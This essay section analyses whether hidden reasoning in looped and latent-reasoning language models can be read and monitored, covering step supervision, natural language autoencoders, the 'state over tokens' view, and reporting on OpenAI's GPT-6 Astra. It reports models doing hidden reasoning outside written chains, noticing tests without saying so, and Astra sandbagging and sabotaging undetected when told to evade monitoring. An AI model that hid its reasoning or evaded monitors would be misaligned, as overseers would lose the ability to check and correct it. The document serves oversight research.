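Critics can object that the readout is only a translation, since RELAY and LOTUS never take their decoded steps as input. A defender can reply that a readout of "6+6÷3" is informative if the next iteration computes "6+2" from the same part of the state. Partial swaps can test this, but they gave mixed results on other latent and looped models, and the RELAY papers report no such tests.

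A more serious problem is that the model may do other computation alongside the labelled steps. Korbak and colleagues note that a chain of thought can look harmless while the harmful reasoning happens in the model's hidden states. The same can happen in a supervised loop, whose states can hold far more information than the labelled text. A successful swap would show that the model uses the labelled step, but it wouldn't rule out that the model also uses other information.

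One reply is to measure how much a model can do outside the text. The *Roadmap* proposes testing which dangerous capabilities models have without their chain of thought, to show that a single forward pass isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. The corresponding test for an aligned looped model would have to remove the labelled content from every iteration and check what the model can still do. This is harder than telling an ordinary model to answer immediately, because the labelled content shares the same vectors with everything else.

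### Labels from a human solution

Step supervision takes its targets from a gold chain, so a readout may learn to show the expected method instead of the one the model used. For example, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search found the gold chain in the latent tokens of a model that had evidently added where the chain subtracts. But when LOTUS solved the problem about duck eggs, its blocks yielded a correct solution that differed from the gold chain, so the supervised readout had not simply learned to reproduce that chain.

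The problem is worse for monitoring than for arithmetic. A mathematics dataset contains no step in which the solver decides to cheat. A readout trained on such data has not been trained to express an intention like "Let's hack", and it might translate a state containing such an intention into the nearest ordinary equation. Adding examples of bad intentions to the training data would help only with the kinds that someone anticipated.

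Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that uses no step labels. It trains two copies of the language model under study. One turns a hidden state into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. If a state held both "6+6÷3" and a copy of the original problem, leaving the copy out of the description should make the reconstruction worse, so training somewhat favours descriptions that include unlabelled content.

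Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used these descriptions to help audit it. They found cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't write this down, and a gold chain wouldn't have included that information either. They checked the findings with other methods.

But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable. Since the two copies learn together, they could in principle develop a private code. A good reconstruction shows that the description captures what is in the state, but the model may not use all of it. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research, and a fluent description could easily produce such confidence.

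Step labels are also scarce outside mathematics and algorithms. Unlike an equation, a step in a plan for negotiating a contract has no obvious beginning and end. Other language models can write step-by-step labels for ordinary text, as Amos and colleagues had one do for their training questions. This makes supervision possible in more areas, but the labels would then reflect the kind of solution the other model tends to write.

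Training for readable output may change what the output reveals. Korbak and colleagues warn that such training can make reasoning less faithful, but Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, improved monitoring by rewarding chains of thought that were informative about the model's own output.

### Finding and correcting an error

Reading the steps helps a person find an error only if the error occurs at an identifiable point in them. Du and colleagues also used their repeated continuations to trace how Qwen3 models came to give wrong answers. They called the rise in a wrong answer's probability sudden if a single step accounted for at least half of it.

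Without thinking mode, the wrong answer suddenly became more likely in 48–56% of wrong responses, so a reader could hope to find one decisive step. With thinking mode, this happened in only 24%, and in 59% the wrong answer became likely gradually. Correcting any single step may do little in those gradual cases. These figures come from written text, where every step is visible, so the difficulty would remain even if the written steps matched the hidden ones perfectly.

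To correct a step, a person also needs a way to change the computation. In RELAY or LOTUS, they would have to edit the hidden state instead of the decoded text. The model might then undo the edit, as Ouro often did when Wang and Reid replaced a concept in one iteration. The design by Amos and colleagues comes closer to allowing corrections because it feeds its written thoughts back into the computation.

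### Written tokens as stored state

All these objections assume that a written step would explain something if it matched an internal computation step. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *State over Tokens*. They compare a language model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The words let the person continue after each reset, but the person may do several calculations in their head before writing a word, and may use abbreviations nobody else understands.

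In their notation, S_k is all the text so far and M is the model:

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

The symbol ⊕ means that the model adds its new token to the end of the text. Models keep hidden states from earlier passes to save time, but these add no information beyond the text, because the same text would always reproduce them. Levy and colleagues therefore describe the tokens as *state*, meaning whatever the next computation needs to continue. A state doesn't have to record how the model arrived at it.

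Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that appears in many counting problems. Starting from C_0 = 1, each number depends on all the earlier ones:

C_n = C_0C_{n−1} + C_1C_{n−2} + … + C_{n−1}C_0

A program that writes one number at a time produces 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needs the first five numbers to compute 42, but few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of the result, because it omits the multiplications and additions. The program could also compute two numbers in each round and write only the second, producing 1, 5, 42.

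The written numbers might not mean what they seem to. A program could add 10 to each number before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program would work just as well.

Suppose a looped model computed this sequence with one iteration per number, and step supervision made each number readable. The readout could learn to subtract 10, which would solve the problem of the shifted code, but it wouldn't reveal the missing arithmetic. The match would pair one stored result with another, so a reader who saw "14" after one iteration and "42" after the next still wouldn't know what happened in between.

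Interventions can recover some of what the list leaves out. The Catalan numbers also follow a shorter rule that uses only the latest number:

C_n = C_{n−1} × (4n − 2) / (n + 1)

Both rules give 42 after 14, so their states look identical. But if an experimenter changes the stored 2 to a 3 just before the last round, the first rule gives 14 + 5 + 9 + 5 + 14 = 47, while the second still gives 42. Testing for a causal match can therefore reveal which earlier results a step uses, and sometimes how it combines them. This explains more than a list of states does, but it covers only the quantities that the experimenter chose to change.

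Levy and colleagues see a conflict between using written reasoning to continue a computation and using it to inform a person. The text that works best for the model may be compressed or unreadable, and text that suits a person may waste space the model needs. Step supervision could create the same conflict inside hidden states, but the evidence so far is mixed. Supervised steps made LOTUS more accurate, but they helped Liu and colleagues' puzzle solver only when it could also re-read a summary of the puzzle.

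The stored-state view overlaps with the case for monitoring, since Korbak and colleagues also describe the chain of thought as working memory and accept that it is incomplete. The two views differ mainly on how far to trust the ordinary meaning of the words. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on human language may incline models to use words in their usual sense, and Lanham and colleagues' finding that reworded chains worked about as well as the originals supports this for one model. Hidden states have no ordinary meaning. Any meaning a readout assigns them comes from the readout's training, so it needs more testing than the meaning of written text does.

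### What each use requires

Some uses of a readable step need only a match in content, while others fail without a match in cause.

| Use | Match required | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flag answers that are probably wrong | Content | Readable chains turn out to be as common with wrong answers as with right ones |
| Give another model worked solutions to learn from | Content | The decoded steps are incorrect |
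| Alert a person to a suspicious plan | Content | The plan never appears in the readout |
| Explain why a model gave an answer | Cause | Later steps use something else |
| Correct a faulty step | Cause | The model ignores or undoes the correction |
| Conclude that a model is safe because its steps look harmless | Cause, plus evidence that no important computation happens elsewhere | Harmful reasoning runs outside the labelled steps |

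Dilgren and Wiegreffe propose the first use because verified chains were much rarer when a model's answer was wrong. A missing chain could be a reason to check the answer. This works as long as missing chains are associated with wrong answers, whether or not the model uses the decoded numbers.

Korbak and colleagues observe that even a monitor with many false alarms can help if having the model try again takes few resources. They add that most of the risk may come from models or attackers that try to evade the monitor. A match in content measured on ordinary problems is weak evidence about what happens when a model or attacker is trying to evade it.

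The last row is the most demanding, and monitoring ordinary text doesn't satisfy it either. According to Korbak and colleagues, a harmless-looking chain is not strong evidence of safety when the task doesn't require written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains. Step supervision directly improves legibility, but it improves coverage only if the labels include all the necessary reasoning.

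### OpenAI's statements about Astra

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that would make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth, also called looping, and notes that the report relied on an anonymous source.

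Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny that Astra used looping, but replied that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim takes this to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers also said the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

This safeguard keeps the hidden computation short so that the model still has to write out its reasoning. With step supervision, the hidden computation can be long, and the aim is to read it. A factor of two is a real limit for calculations in which each step depends on the one before, but a weaker limit where a shortcut exists. If the trend that Merrill and Sabharwal found in small transformers continued, going from 24 to 48 layers would raise the number of rearrangements a model can track from about 300 to about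 9,600.

Several critics were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. They told Kahn that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until models' reasoning was completely opaque. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

Pachocki had signed Korbak and colleagues' paper, as had two of the critics, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Constantin (2026) points this out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* because Korbak and colleagues' paper recommends that developers report such changes. Whether the recommendation applies to Astra is open to dispute, because its wording suggests documenting a decision to use an architecture without monitorable reasoning, and OpenAI's position is that Astra's reasoning can still be monitored.

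OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring has become harder. Its *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It calls preserving the ability to monitor chains of thought a core research goal, but says it also needs auditing methods that don't depend on them.

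The cause of the decline is less clear. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed it to the models' growing intelligence rather than to changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November by OpenAI researchers including Pachocki, supports part of this explanation. Models that were better at predicting text before further training could also do more reasoning without writing it down. But some architectural changes had the same effect, so architecture can't be ruled out as a factor in general. The researchers expect models' written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring them as they grow more capable.

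In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the writer draganover asks all leading developers to publish figures on how this hidden ability grows as their models get better at predicting text. OpenAI has released such figures and said it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that it did not explain how it would define that limit.
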